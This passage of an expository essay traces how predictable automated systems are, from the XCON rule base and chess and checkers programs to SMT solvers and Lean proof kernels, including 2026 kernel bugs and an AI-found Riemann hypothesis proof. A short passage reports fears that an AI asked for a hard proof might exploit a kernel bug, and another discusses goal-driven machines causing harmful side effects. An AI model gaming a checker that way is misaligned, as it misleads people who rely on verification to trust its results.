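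### How a correct rule can break another

Some of R1's rules can't be understood on their own. The program divides its work into subtasks, such as assigning power supplies, and in 1980 it had 84 rules for ending them. Each of these rules has only one condition, that its subtask is the current one. The rule runs only when no other rule in the subtask can, because the others all have the same condition plus more, and OPS therefore prefers them. None of this appears in the rule's text, so someone who read it alone would think that the program ended every subtask as soon as it began. McDermott admits in a footnote that a single general rule could have replaced all 84.

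This preference for special cases can do harm when someone adds a rule. Suppose a small rule base contains the following:

- *place-drive*: if a disk drive has no place yet and a cabinet has a free slot, put the drive in the slot and add a cable for it to the order.

The company then starts selling a drive so heavy that it needs a support rail, and a programmer adds another rule:

- *place-heavy-drive*: if a heavy disk drive has no place yet, a cabinet has a free slot, and a support rail is available, put the drive in the slot on the rail.

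The new rule is correct, and the programmer has not changed the old one. But when an order includes a heavy drive, both rules match, and the new one runs first because it also matches the statement about the rail. It gives the drive a place, so *place-drive* no longer applies and nothing adds the cable. The programmer could see this at once in a log of the run and fix it in minutes. But to prevent the mistake, the programmer would have had to remember that *place-drive* both placed the drive and added the cable.

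OPS5 also gives priority to rules that match newer entries in working memory, so a rule can affect others that seem unrelated to it. Suppose a disk drive and a tape drive both need a cabinet's one free slot, and a separate rule places each kind of device. If the tape drive's entry is newer, the tape drive gets the slot. Now suppose a programmer adds a rule that records every disk drive's voltage during an earlier subtask. This changes the disk drive's entry, and OPS5 treats a changed entry as new, so the disk drive gets the slot instead.

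Order mattered in MYCIN too. Compton, Ramadan and colleagues point out in *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* that MYCIN's developers listed the conditions within a rule in order of importance, because the program asked its questions in that order. The rule base did not record this reason. A later programmer could easily have rearranged the conditions without changing the rule's logical meaning, and the program would then have asked doctors a different series of questions.

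R1's subtasks limited many of these effects. Its rules generally applied only within a particular subtask, and in 1980 a subtask had about eight rules on average. A programmer who changed one of them had about seven closely competing rules to consider rather than 771. Which matching rule ran first often made no difference, for example when two identical parts were available.

The program was also easy to extend, at least early on. In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott describes two unplanned additions. R1 always added missing parts to an incomplete order, but the factory preferred to assemble what it had while it asked the customer about the rest, so developers extended R1 to configure such orders a second time without the added parts. They also extended it to follow special instructions from customers who bought many similar machines. Both additions required "virtually no change to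 the rules already there". Compton and colleagues agree that programmers could add rules to such systems very easily, but they say that the additions "invariably affected the prior performance of the system". Both observations can be true, because adding *place-heavy-drive* changes how *place-drive* behaves without changing its text.

### Twelve mistakes in fifty orders

In October and November 1979, six experts checked R1's configurations for DEC's 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes. Ten of these involved a finer level of detail than the people who normally did the job worked out. After corrections, R1 configured all the orders properly.

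The experts could do this without reading the rules, because they knew what a correct configuration looked like. They could predict most of R1's output from the purpose of the program, and wherever the output differed, they had probably found a mistake. The rules became useful once a mistake had been found. McDermott describes finding the rule responsible, asking an expert what was wrong with its conditions, and either changing it or splitting it into two rules for situations that R1 had not distinguished.

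Fifty orders turned out to be a small sample. From May to December 1980, staff at DEC's factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, although many people at the company had expected R1 to get at least 90% right by then. The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes: wrong descriptions of parts, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the input, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Wrong or missing rules therefore affected roughly 16% of orders. McDermott thought R1 was simply inexperienced, because it had processed only a tiny fraction of possible orders.

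Bobrow and colleagues report that by 1986 the program was configuring more than 97% of orders for VAX-11 systems, though some of those configurations may have contained mistakes. They also report that it worked faster and more accurately than DEC's staff had. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of university lecture notes, puts its accuracy by 1986 at 95 to 98%, after 80,000 orders, and its savings at 25 million dollars a year. This accuracy is hard to compare with the earlier figures without knowing what counted as an error. Still, DEC kept the program in daily use, and there is little doubt that it was worth having.

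### From 250 rules to 6,200

McDermott recorded the size of the rule base up to the end of 1980. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history that draws on a 1984 retrospective by McDermott and DEC's Judith Bachant, gives figures for the next few years. The last figure comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Rules | Source |
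|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after the rewrite in OPS5 | about 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | McDermott |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

New products account for only part of this growth. Of the first 2,500 or so rules DEC added to the original system, Bobrow and colleagues attribute about 35% to new types of computer and 15% to new jobs such as planning the layout of cables. Nearly 40% made major refinements to what the program already knew, and the remaining 10% made minor ones. McDermott had already noticed in 1979 that R1 needed twice as many rules for special situations as for the basic task. One rule takes over from another in special situations, so the rules DEC added most often were the kind most likely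 to interfere with existing ones.

DEC needed a permanent staff to keep the program up to date. McDermott had spent less than one person-year building the version that DEC tested. In 1980 DEC set up a group of 12 people to take it over. Five maintained and extended the program, three collected data on parts, three worked out how other departments would use it, and one managed the rest. The five programmers each needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5. By 1986 DEC had put more than 50 person-years into the program, and Bobrow and colleagues judged the cost of maintenance "still high, but very worthwhile".

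Soloway and colleagues report that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. They found the program's performance satisfactory but say that changing it was becoming more and more difficult. One would expect this difficulty if rules interfere with one another. Between 1979 and 1987 the number of rules grew 25-fold, but the number of pairs of rules grew more than 600-fold, from about 31,000 to about 19 million. Most of these pairs belong to different subtasks and never compete directly, but the people maintaining the program have to know which ones do.

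### RIME

DEC's remedy was a new rule language, RIME ("R1's implicit made explicit"). RIME requires programmers to state each rule's role in the program, which in OPS5 often depends on how the rule's conditions compare with those of other rules. Some rules propose what to do next, others eliminate proposals, and others carry out the proposal that remains. If a rule for heavy drives is meant to overrule the ordinary one, its author has to write it as a rule that eliminates a proposal, so a reader who wonders why the ordinary rule didn't run knows to check the rules of that kind.

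There is little published evidence that this helped. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while DEC was still writing the new version of XCON, so they could only predict how maintainers would fare with it. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call the maintenance of the old version a "nightmare" and blame such problems largely on rules whose functions nobody had properly specified. Their account supports the reasoning behind RIME but doesn't show that RIME made XCON easier to maintain.

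The 1980 rewrite, for which there are better figures, changed the program's organization as well as its language. It would have taken one person four months, and it cut about 750 rules to 500 even though the new version could do more. About 100 of the old rules tested whether R1 had reached a goal and turned out to be unnecessary. Another 50 looked up details that OPS5 could handle without them, and the group eliminated about 150 more by removing repetition, finding more general rules or simplifying the program's strategies. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit makes a rule base "convoluted" and harder for people to understand, and he expected that R1 would need more than one such rewrite. By December 1980 it had 850 rules again. A rewrite can tidy up what programmers have learned so far, but RIME also had to keep the program understandable as they added to it.

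Others had similar ideas. *A State Transition Model for Building Rule-Based Systems* (1989), from Bell Labs, argues that rules express small, independent inferences well but the overall structure of a solution poorly, and proposes a separate model for that structure. Yen and colleagues built CLASP, a system in which a rule names an operation, such as displaying a car's status, and separate methods describe how to perform it in different circumstances. For each operation, the programmer chooses how the program selects among the methods that apply. When displaying a car's status, the program should use all of them, so that a warning about low tire pressure doesn't suppress one about brake fluid. For another operation, the programmer might want only the most specific method. Yen and colleagues argue that this makes rules more predictable, but they support the argument with a simple example rather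 than a trial on a rule base of XCON's size.

In ripple-down rules, a method from Compton and colleagues, people add rules but never edit or delete them. When the program reaches a wrong conclusion, an expert adds a correction at the end of the chain of rules that led to it, and the correction applies only to cases that follow the same chain. The program also stores the case that prompted each rule, and rejects any new rule that would change the conclusion of a stored case it already handles correctly. PEIRS, a program that interpreted pathology reports, grew this way to about 2,400 rules and stayed in routine use for four years. An expert added the rules without programming help, at about one every three minutes, and the effort of adding a rule stayed nearly constant as the program grew.

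This comes much closer to the original promise for rules, but it has drawbacks. Knowledge in one chain is not available in another, so experts sometimes have to enter it twice, although Compton and colleagues found less repetition than one might expect. The protection also covers only the stored cases, so a correction may still be wrong for the next patient whose case reaches it. PEIRS also had an easier task than XCON, because it chose among ready-made conclusions, while XCON had to put together a computer configuration.

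### Programs that check rules

The side effects of new rules led to a field of research on checking rule bases, according to Compton and colleagues. Researchers wrote programs that look for rules with the same conditions but contradictory actions, rules that can never apply, and rules that could trigger one another forever.

Some properties of XCON's finished configurations would have been easy to check. A few lines of code could confirm that no two panels occupy the same space, or that no massbus, a connection for disk and tape drives, has more than eight drives assigned to it. Like the judge that Melo and colleagues propose for AI models, such a check works whichever rules produced the output. But McDermott notes that no simple test can establish that a configuration is complete, because judging completeness requires detailed knowledge of all the parts.

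Checking the rules themselves is harder. Baralis and Widom's 1994 tests, which look for possible loops and for pairs of rules whose order matters, were designed for databases, but the same reasoning applies to R1. Another of R1's rules adds a power supply to the order when a module needs one and none is available, which allows *supply* to run. *Supply* then uses up the power supply, which can allow the other rule to run for the next module. Because each rule can trigger the other, the test can't confirm that they ever stop. They do stop, because each round powers one more module and an order contains a limited number of modules. But this argument assumes that no other rule keeps adding modules, so someone would also have to check the rules that dealt with missing parts, of which R1 had 127 in 1980.

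The test for order would flag the mistake with the heavy disk drive, because *place-drive* and *place-heavy-drive* each make the other's condition false. The programmer would get a warning before any computer shipped without a cable. In R1, however, the same test would also flag *supply* and *supply-with-regulator*, and it would pair each of the 84 rules for leaving a subtask with every other rule in its subtask and flag those pairs too. Nearly 600 warnings would be about rules that work as their author intended, and a programmer could easily overlook the one that mattered. If programmers state the intended order, a checking program can skip those pairs and report only the pairs whose order nobody has chosen.

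## Checkers and chess programs, whose moves surprise but whose results do not

XCON was hard to follow because it had thousands of rules and DEC kept adding more. The rules of chess fit on a page or two and rarely change, and a basic chess program adds only a short procedure to them. Yet people who know every line of a strong program can't predict its next move, because it chooses each move by searching through far more positions than anyone could examine. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, traces the usual design back to the paper programs of the 1940s. In this design, one part of the program looks ahead and another scores the positions it finds.

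### Searching a game tree

The program lists every legal move in the current position, then every legal reply to each move, then every answer to each reply. This tree of positions is usually too large to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and scores the positions there with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is ahead. A simple one gives a pawn 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and subtracts Black's total from White's. Better ones also count other features, such as how many legal moves each side has.

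Suppose the two sides are level, White is to move, and White has three possible moves with three possible replies to each. The scores after the replies are:

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop takes pawn | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Queen takes pawn | −8 | +1 | +1 | −8 |
| Rook takes knight | +3 | −2 | +3 | −2 |

Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so each of White's moves is worth only the lowest number in its row. White should therefore take the pawn with the bishop, since 0 is the best of the three worst cases. This method is called minimax. A program that looked only one move ahead would take the knight and gain three points, but Black would then take the rook.

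The program can skip some of this work. Once it knows that the bishop move guarantees 0, it can drop the queen move as soon as it finds the reply worth −8, because the other replies can't make that move better. It can drop the rook move after the second reply for the same reason. It then scores six positions instead of nine and still makes the same choice. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, saves much more work in deeper trees. If each position has *b* possible moves and the program looks *d* moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, the full tree has about *b*<sup>*d*</sup> positions. In the best case, pruning cuts this to about *b*<sup>*d*/2</sup>, according to *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007).

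A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so looking two moves ahead means examining about 1,200 positions, four moves 1.5 million, and twelve moves 3.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million positions per second. At that speed it would have needed over 500 years to search the full twelve-move tree, but only about nine seconds with perfect pruning. A person checking one position per second would need more than six years to check the positions Deep Blue could evaluate in one second.

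A person can run a very small search by hand. In 1952 Turing tried to put a chess program he had written with David Champernowne on the Manchester computer. The machine couldn't run it, so he played a game by following the instructions on paper, reportedly taking about half an hour per move.

### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, attacked the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He granted that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later". But he argued that this could take longer than the machine takes to act, perhaps even generations longer, and that their criticism might then come too late to be useful.

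Wiener's main example was a checkers program that the computer scientist Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM. Wiener reported that it could beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He thought such machines had escaped from their makers' "completely effective control".

Samuel had described the program the year before in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction, and a list of features that might matter in a position, but did not tell it how much weight to give each feature or even whether the feature was good or bad. The program learned this as it played. When looking ahead gave a position a different score from the one its evaluation function gave directly, it adjusted the weights to narrow the gap. Samuel found that it could learn to play better than he did in 8 or 10 hours of machine time.

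Samuel nevertheless rejected Wiener's conclusion in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He insisted that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. Its apparent intentions, he argued, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

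Wiener was right about predicting individual moves. Samuel could not have foreseen all of his program's moves, or he could have played as well as it did. Every move follows from the program and the games it has played, and in that sense "nothing comes out which has not been put in." But as Turing had pointed out ten years earlier, people who know the premises don't automatically know the consequences.

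Samuel was right that one can trace a move, at least in principle, since the program contains only instructions and numbers that those instructions have changed. He was also right that the program's aim came from him. Some properties of its play were easy to establish in advance. For example, it would never make an illegal move, however its weights changed, because it chose from a list of legal ones.

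Wiener's argument about speed is sound, but checkers is a weak example of it. The program waits for its opponent after every move, so Samuel could have taken a week to study its last move before replying. A machine that controls a factory or a weapon might not wait. Samuel never accepted this view. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called Wiener's fears largely unjustified.

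### Deep Blue

Deep Blue grew out of a chess machine that Feng-hsiung Hsu began in 1985 as a student at Carnegie Mellon University. It lost a six-game match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in February 1996, and an improved version won the rematch by 3½–2½ in May 1997. Its evaluation function had about 8,000 parts. *Learning to Play* says their weights were tuned using a database of master games, but the team actually set most of them by hand.

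This makes Deep Blue a purer example of a readable system than today's leading engines. Stockfish, one of the strongest, still searches a tree, but since 2023 it has scored positions entirely with a neural network, whose millions of learned numbers mean little to a reader. If people can't foresee what Deep Blue will do, it isn't because its evaluation function is unreadable.

Even a second copy of Deep Blue might not have predicted the first one's moves. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, a 1996 interview, Horgan asked whether the computer always makes the same move in the same position. Hsu answered that it might not, even with the same program and hardware. The search ran on many processors at once, which introduced some randomness. Predicting a move with certainty would therefore require knowing both the program and how the work unfolded on the processors.

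Deep Blue's moves were also hard to trace afterwards. When IBM's press officer suggested that the team explain some of the moves from the first game, Murray Campbell said this was difficult because each move came from a search of some 20 billion positions. The computer printed only the principal line, the sequence of moves it calculated as best for both sides, which doesn't explain why it rejected the other moves. Someone puzzled by a rejected move could enter it and let the program search for the best reply. This is often enough to explain a single decision, but nobody could go through the whole search this way.

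The team could still be certain about some of the computer's behavior. Campbell told Horgan that it would never accept a draw, because its rules did not allow it to, although its human operators could accept one on its behalf. This restriction, like the legality of its moves, held in every game regardless of what the search found.

### Vingean uncertainty

Deep Blue's programmers also knew its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure what actions an intelligent program will take but more confident about their outcome. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

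Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would play could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. People who build a program that plays better than they do therefore cannot predict all its moves, at least "without machine aid", as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* puts it. They can still predict some moves, for example when only one is legal.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue to show that predicting a game's result can draw on more than the probabilities of individual moves. Before each move, a human player estimates how likely Deep Blue is to choose each legal move, and RandomBlue then picks one at random with those probabilities. Suppose the player always gives a 10% chance to moves that look like blunders, and this estimate is accurate. Both opponents will then play such a move about four times in a 40-move game. RandomBlue's will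 mostly be real blunders, so the player can expect an early win. But Deep Blue makes such a move only when its search has rated it above all the others, so the player should expect to lose sooner. The player is equally uncertain about the next move in both games, so the difference in expected results comes entirely from knowing how Deep Blue chooses.

According to Arbital, the programmers knew that Deep Blue would try to win, which is weaker than knowing that it would win. In its twelve match games against Kasparov, Deep Blue won three, lost four and drew five. Campbell told Horgan that before the first match some people had predicted a 6–0 win for Kasparov and others a large win for the computer, and that the team itself had been unsure how the two would match up. The manager, Chung-Jen Tan, had hoped for a chess rating of around 2,800, which was about Kasparov's own. Players with equal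 ratings can expect to score half the points each, so knowing Deep Blue's goal was of little help in predicting who would win.

The result becomes predictable only when one side is much stronger. Joseph Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, said that any cheap commercial program could thrash him, so he could safely have bet on Deep Blue against himself. But he knew this from watching programs play. The code shows that a program chooses moves that lead to positions with higher scores, though people usually have to see its games to learn how good those scores are.

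A program that can't search to the end of the game chooses the move with the best score it can find, but the best score does not always lead to a win. In 1990 the checkers program Chinook, built by Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta, played the champion Marion Tinsley. When Chinook made its tenth move, Tinsley said at once, "You're going to regret that." The program resigned 26 moves later, when its search finally reached the loss. Schaeffer later found that Tinsley had chosen the only strategy that could have beaten it. The programmers knew Chinook was designed to win, but knowing this would not have warned them that it was going to lose.

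Knowing that a program will win doesn't let us predict effects that its goal leaves out. Suppose a teacher wants a chess program to beat beginners gently, in long games that they can learn from. The teacher can know that the program will win without knowing whether it will crush a child in ten moves, which an ordinary evaluation function doesn't penalize. In chess such side effects are minor, since a move only rearranges pieces on a board. Wiener worried about machines whose actions have wider effects. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production that bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with unsellable bottles, and a machine trained on war games that wins on points at the cost of national survival. In both cases we can easily predict that the machine will achieve its goal, and the harm comes from achieving it.

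*What is Vingean uncertainty?*, a short explainer, makes the same point about a future superintelligence whose goals differ from people's. People could predict that it would succeed but not what it would do to get there. One remedy, as with the bank's payments to blocked accounts, is to make a particular action impossible for the program. But someone has to identify each harmful action beforehand, which is hardest when the program finds actions that people haven't thought of.

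### Solving a game completely

Arbital notes one exception to Vingean uncertainty, a game so simple that people already know the best play. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. We can solve this game by working backwards. A player who faces one or two counters can take them all and win. A player who faces three must leave one or two, and loses. A player who faces four or five can leave three, and wins. The pattern continues, so the player to move loses whenever the number of counters is a multiple of three. A perfect player always leaves a multiple of three if possible, and anyone can predict those moves.

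Computers have done the same for the endings of checkers and chess, where nobody has found such a neat pattern. The result is an endgame tablebase, a stored list of positions and their correct outcomes. Schaeffer and colleagues began with every checkers position that has one piece, used those results to solve the positions with two, and continued up to ten. They marked each of the 39 trillion positions as a win, a loss or a draw, and compressed the results into 237 gigabytes.

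Checkers has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions, too many to list, so the group also searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached the tablebase. A proof that a player can always avoid losing must cover every move the opponent might make, but only one good answer to each. This and pruning reduced the forward search to roughly 10<sup>14</sup> positions. In 2007, eighteen years after the project began, the group announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Top players had long expected this, but the group also had an explicit strategy with which a program never loses, whichever color it plays.

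That holds for every possible game against the program, however strong or strange the opponent. But the proof does not necessarily contain the way to win if the opponent makes a mistake. It also does not make the play easy to understand. One ten-piece position in the tablebase is a forced win that takes 279 moves, counting both sides. A person can replay all the moves and check each against the tablebase without finding any reason for them that could be put into words.

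The guarantee also depends on the calculation being right. It used more than 200 processors at its peak, and the group worried about programming bugs and errors in copying data. They checked all the results for consistency, and independent calculations confirmed some of them. They also argued that a single wrong result 40 moves from the start would almost certainly not change the answer. This is good evidence, but weaker than the evidence for the five-state busy beaver proof, which Coq has verified in full.

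Chess is too large for the same treatment. Its tablebases cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and a game starts with 32. A program that consults them plays the last part of the game without error, but it may reach that part in a losing position.

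## Automated provers, which search unpredictably and check reliably

Schaeffer's group had to rely largely on its own search programs when it announced that checkers is a draw. Programs that prove theorems also search enormous numbers of possibilities, and their users often can't tell beforehand whether a search will succeed. But a successful search can produce a proof, and a much simpler program can check every step of that proof without repeating the search.

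### How an SMT solver works

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a list of logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar objects and tries to determine whether they can all be true at once. If they can, it gives values that make them true. Programmers use solvers to look for mistakes in software, and some companies use them to check who has access to what.

To prove something with a solver, one asks it for a counterexample. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any of the bank's three rules could raise an interest rate from below 4% to 4% or more. If *r* is the old rate and *s* the new one, a counterexample must satisfy three formulas:

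- *r* < 4
- *s* ≥ 4
- *s* = 0, or *s* = 2, or both *r* < 3 and *s* = *r* + 1

The last formula has three alternatives, one for each rule. Suppose the solver tries *s* = 0 first. Its arithmetic component finds that this contradicts *s* ≥ 4, so the solver rules it out. It rules out *s* = 2 for the same reason. The third alternative makes *s* less than 4, which also contradicts *s* ≥ 4. The solver therefore answers "unsatisfiable", meaning that no counterexample exists and the 4% ceiling holds.

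A query about real software can involve thousands of such choices. After each one, the solver works out what follows from it. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices responsible, adds a formula that forbids that combination, and backs up far enough to change one of them. These steps are all logically sound, but they don't determine which alternative to try next. Solvers handle this form of conflict resolution with rules of thumb, such as preferring variables involved in recent contradictions. When several variables are equally good, something arbitrary has to break the tie, such as their order in the file.

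Formulas that begin with "for every" are harder. The formula "for every position *i*, a[*i*] is less than a[*i* + 1]" stands for infinitely many statements, and the solver has to guess which ones will be useful. A common rule of thumb is to add the statement for a position whenever that position comes up. But the statement for position 0 mentions position 1, the statement for position 1 mentions position 2, and the solver can go on like this until it runs out of time. Better rules of thumb help, but none works for every formula, because satisfiability is undecidable for formulas of this kind. Like the busy beaver deciders, a solver may therefore answer "unknown". An answer of "unsatisfiable" is reliable unless the solver has a bug.

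### Proofs that fail when a variable gets a new name

A solver normally repeats the same steps when given the same file, settings and random seed, but a small change to the file can greatly alter its behavior. Programmers who want to prove their software correct often write it in languages such as Dafny or F*, which turn claims about each procedure into queries for a solver. They have long complained that a query that used to pass can time out after someone has only renamed a variable.

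In *Mariposa* (2023), Yi Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University measured how often this happens. They collected queries from six large verification projects and made many variants of each by renaming its symbols, shuffling the order of its statements, or changing the solver's random seed. None of these changes affects whether the formulas can all be true. They ran the variants with a time limit on eight versions of Z3, a widely used solver, and called a query unstable if the solver proved some of its variants but not others. A few percent of the queries were unstable with the latest version. Newer versions of Z3 were sometimes less stable on these projects than older ones.

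Even a few percent of unstable queries can cause a lot of trouble. If a project has 5,000 queries, 2% of them are unstable, and each unstable query fails one time in ten, about ten proofs will fail after an upgrade that affects every query. The programmers won't know whether those failures come from mistakes in their software.

Researchers have since tried several remedies. In 2024 Zhou's group found that the solver needed only a tiny part of most queries, and the rest was background facts about the program. Most of the unstable queries became stable when the group removed the irrelevant facts. But nobody can be certain which facts are irrelevant until they have a proof, so the group wrote a filter that guesses by following shared symbols outward from the claim. The filter helped less often than removing the facts known to be irrelevant.

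In *Using Normalization to Improve SMT Solver Stability* (2024), Daneshvar Amrollahi and colleagues convert each query to a standard form before the solver starts, so that renamed or reordered versions come out the same. A perfect conversion is possible but takes too much computing, so they use an approximate one. This reduces the variation in running times. But the standard version of a query may still be hard to solve, and the conversion doesn't help when a programmer makes a small change that alters the meaning.

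Cazamariposas, a 2025 tool from Zhou's group, takes a query that has failed, looks for a variant that succeeds, and compares the two runs to find a "for every" formula that caused the failure. In most cases it narrowed the problem to one formula and suggested a change that made the query stable. A log of the failed run alone would be much less useful, since it may contain a huge number of sound steps with no indication of which ones were unproductive.

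### Heavy-tailed running times

In the late 1990s the computer scientists Carla Gomes and Bart Selman and their colleagues studied a simpler form of the same problem. They ran a search program many times on one puzzle, changing only the random choices that broke ties. Some of the puzzles they used were partly filled Latin squares, grids in which every symbol must appear exactly once in each row and column. Many runs finished after undoing hardly any choices, while others took thousands of times longer. The average running time didn't stabilize as they added more runs, because occasionally a new run took longer than all the earlier ones combined. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

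The earlier the program makes a mistake, the more work it wastes. Suppose one of its choices rules out every solution, but it can only detect this by trying every combination of the choices that remain. If 20 yes-or-no choices remain, it has to try about a million combinations, compared with only four if two choices remain.

A simple model shows how this affects the average. Suppose a run takes 1 step with probability 90%, 10 steps with 9%, 100 steps with 0.9%, and so on. Each length adds 0.9 steps to the average (1 × 0.9, 10 × 0.09, 100 × 0.009), so if runs can be arbitrarily long, the average is infinite. Even someone who knew these probabilities exactly could not predict whether the next run would take one step or a million.

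Restarting is a remedy in this model. If the program stops after one step and starts again with new random choices, it needs only about 1.1 steps on average, and the chance that it needs more than six attempts is one in a million. Gomes, Selman and Henry Kautz showed in 1998 that restarts can greatly speed up real search programs, and modern solvers routinely use them. But restarting doesn't help when even the shortest run is very long.

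### Proof assistants and their kernels

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs that a computer can check in full. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A project led by Hales to formally prove the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. AI has made this work far quicker. In 2026, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 13 million lines.

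Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, accepts a proof only if a small component called the kernel verifies every step. The check is the same whether a person wrote the steps by hand or a solver or AI model found them in a search that nobody could follow.

A formal proof can be very long without becoming less certain, because a correct kernel lets no mistakes through, however many steps it checks. By contrast, if people writing ordinary proofs make one unnoticed mistake in every 10,000 steps, a proof with 100,000 steps will contain about ten.

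But kernels are programs too, and can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with the help of AI. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the error in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The kernel rewrites certain complicated definitions as simpler ones, and some parts of a definition could vanish in the process without being checked. A meaningless expression in one of those parts made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which anything follows. De Moura and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after they received a report of the bug.

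A second checker can catch errors that the first one misses, but both can fail on the same proof. Kumar's false proof also passed nanoda, a checker written independently by another programmer. Nanoda did check the place that the kernel skipped, but that version had an unrelated bug of its own. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, compared independent checkers to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere and that then breaks down too. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

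The bugs were worrying because AI models had become good at finding them. Some people feared that an AI asked for a difficult proof might look for a hole in the kernel instead. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI try this without being told to. He still set out to build a checker that provably never accepts a false proof. Under his supervision, Claude wrote both the checker, con-leche, and the proof about it.

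Con-leche still depends on some assumptions. The proof about it assumes that set theory has no contradictions, and Lean's ordinary kernel checked that proof. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the compiler used to turn con-leche into a working program could also have a bug. Joachim Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking procedure. Two unrelated compilers are very unlikely to share a bug. Anyone can now run a proof through all of these checkers with one command.

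### Seventeen million lines

These checkers soon faced an extreme test in the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). It implies the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

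On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of guiding the work toward a promising approach, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Shortly before the announcement, forecasts on Metaculus had pointed to a proof around 2035. The proof implies that Shunia's 120-state Turing machine, which halts only if the hypothesis is false, will never halt.

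The proof was 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper, too long for anyone to read in a day, or probably in a year. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that the proof was seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and that only one of its more than 175,000 files had any comments.

Checking the proof took much less time. Andrew Sutherland had the first results within hours (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). All the files compiled without errors. Nanoda accepted the whole proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche because the one that came with Lean did not support one kind of definition in the proof and gave no verdict. A third checker, lean4lean,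 reached its step limit on five files and accepted them once he raised it. Like a solver, a checker can run out of time or meet something it can't handle, but then it doesn't accept the proof.

The next day the communities behind Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressing "full confidence" in the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code. Several checkers written in different programming languages had also accepted the proof, working from a plain export of it so that no malicious code in Alpöge's files could interfere.

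*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. Michael Rubinstein ran two kernels and also listed the axioms on which the proof depends. The list matters because a kernel would accept a proof even if its author had added the conclusion, or something equally strong, as an axiom. This proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

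Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose AI had found the proof. Readers don't have to trust the tool, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks using the scripts Rubinstein published and the exported proof Sutherland published.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

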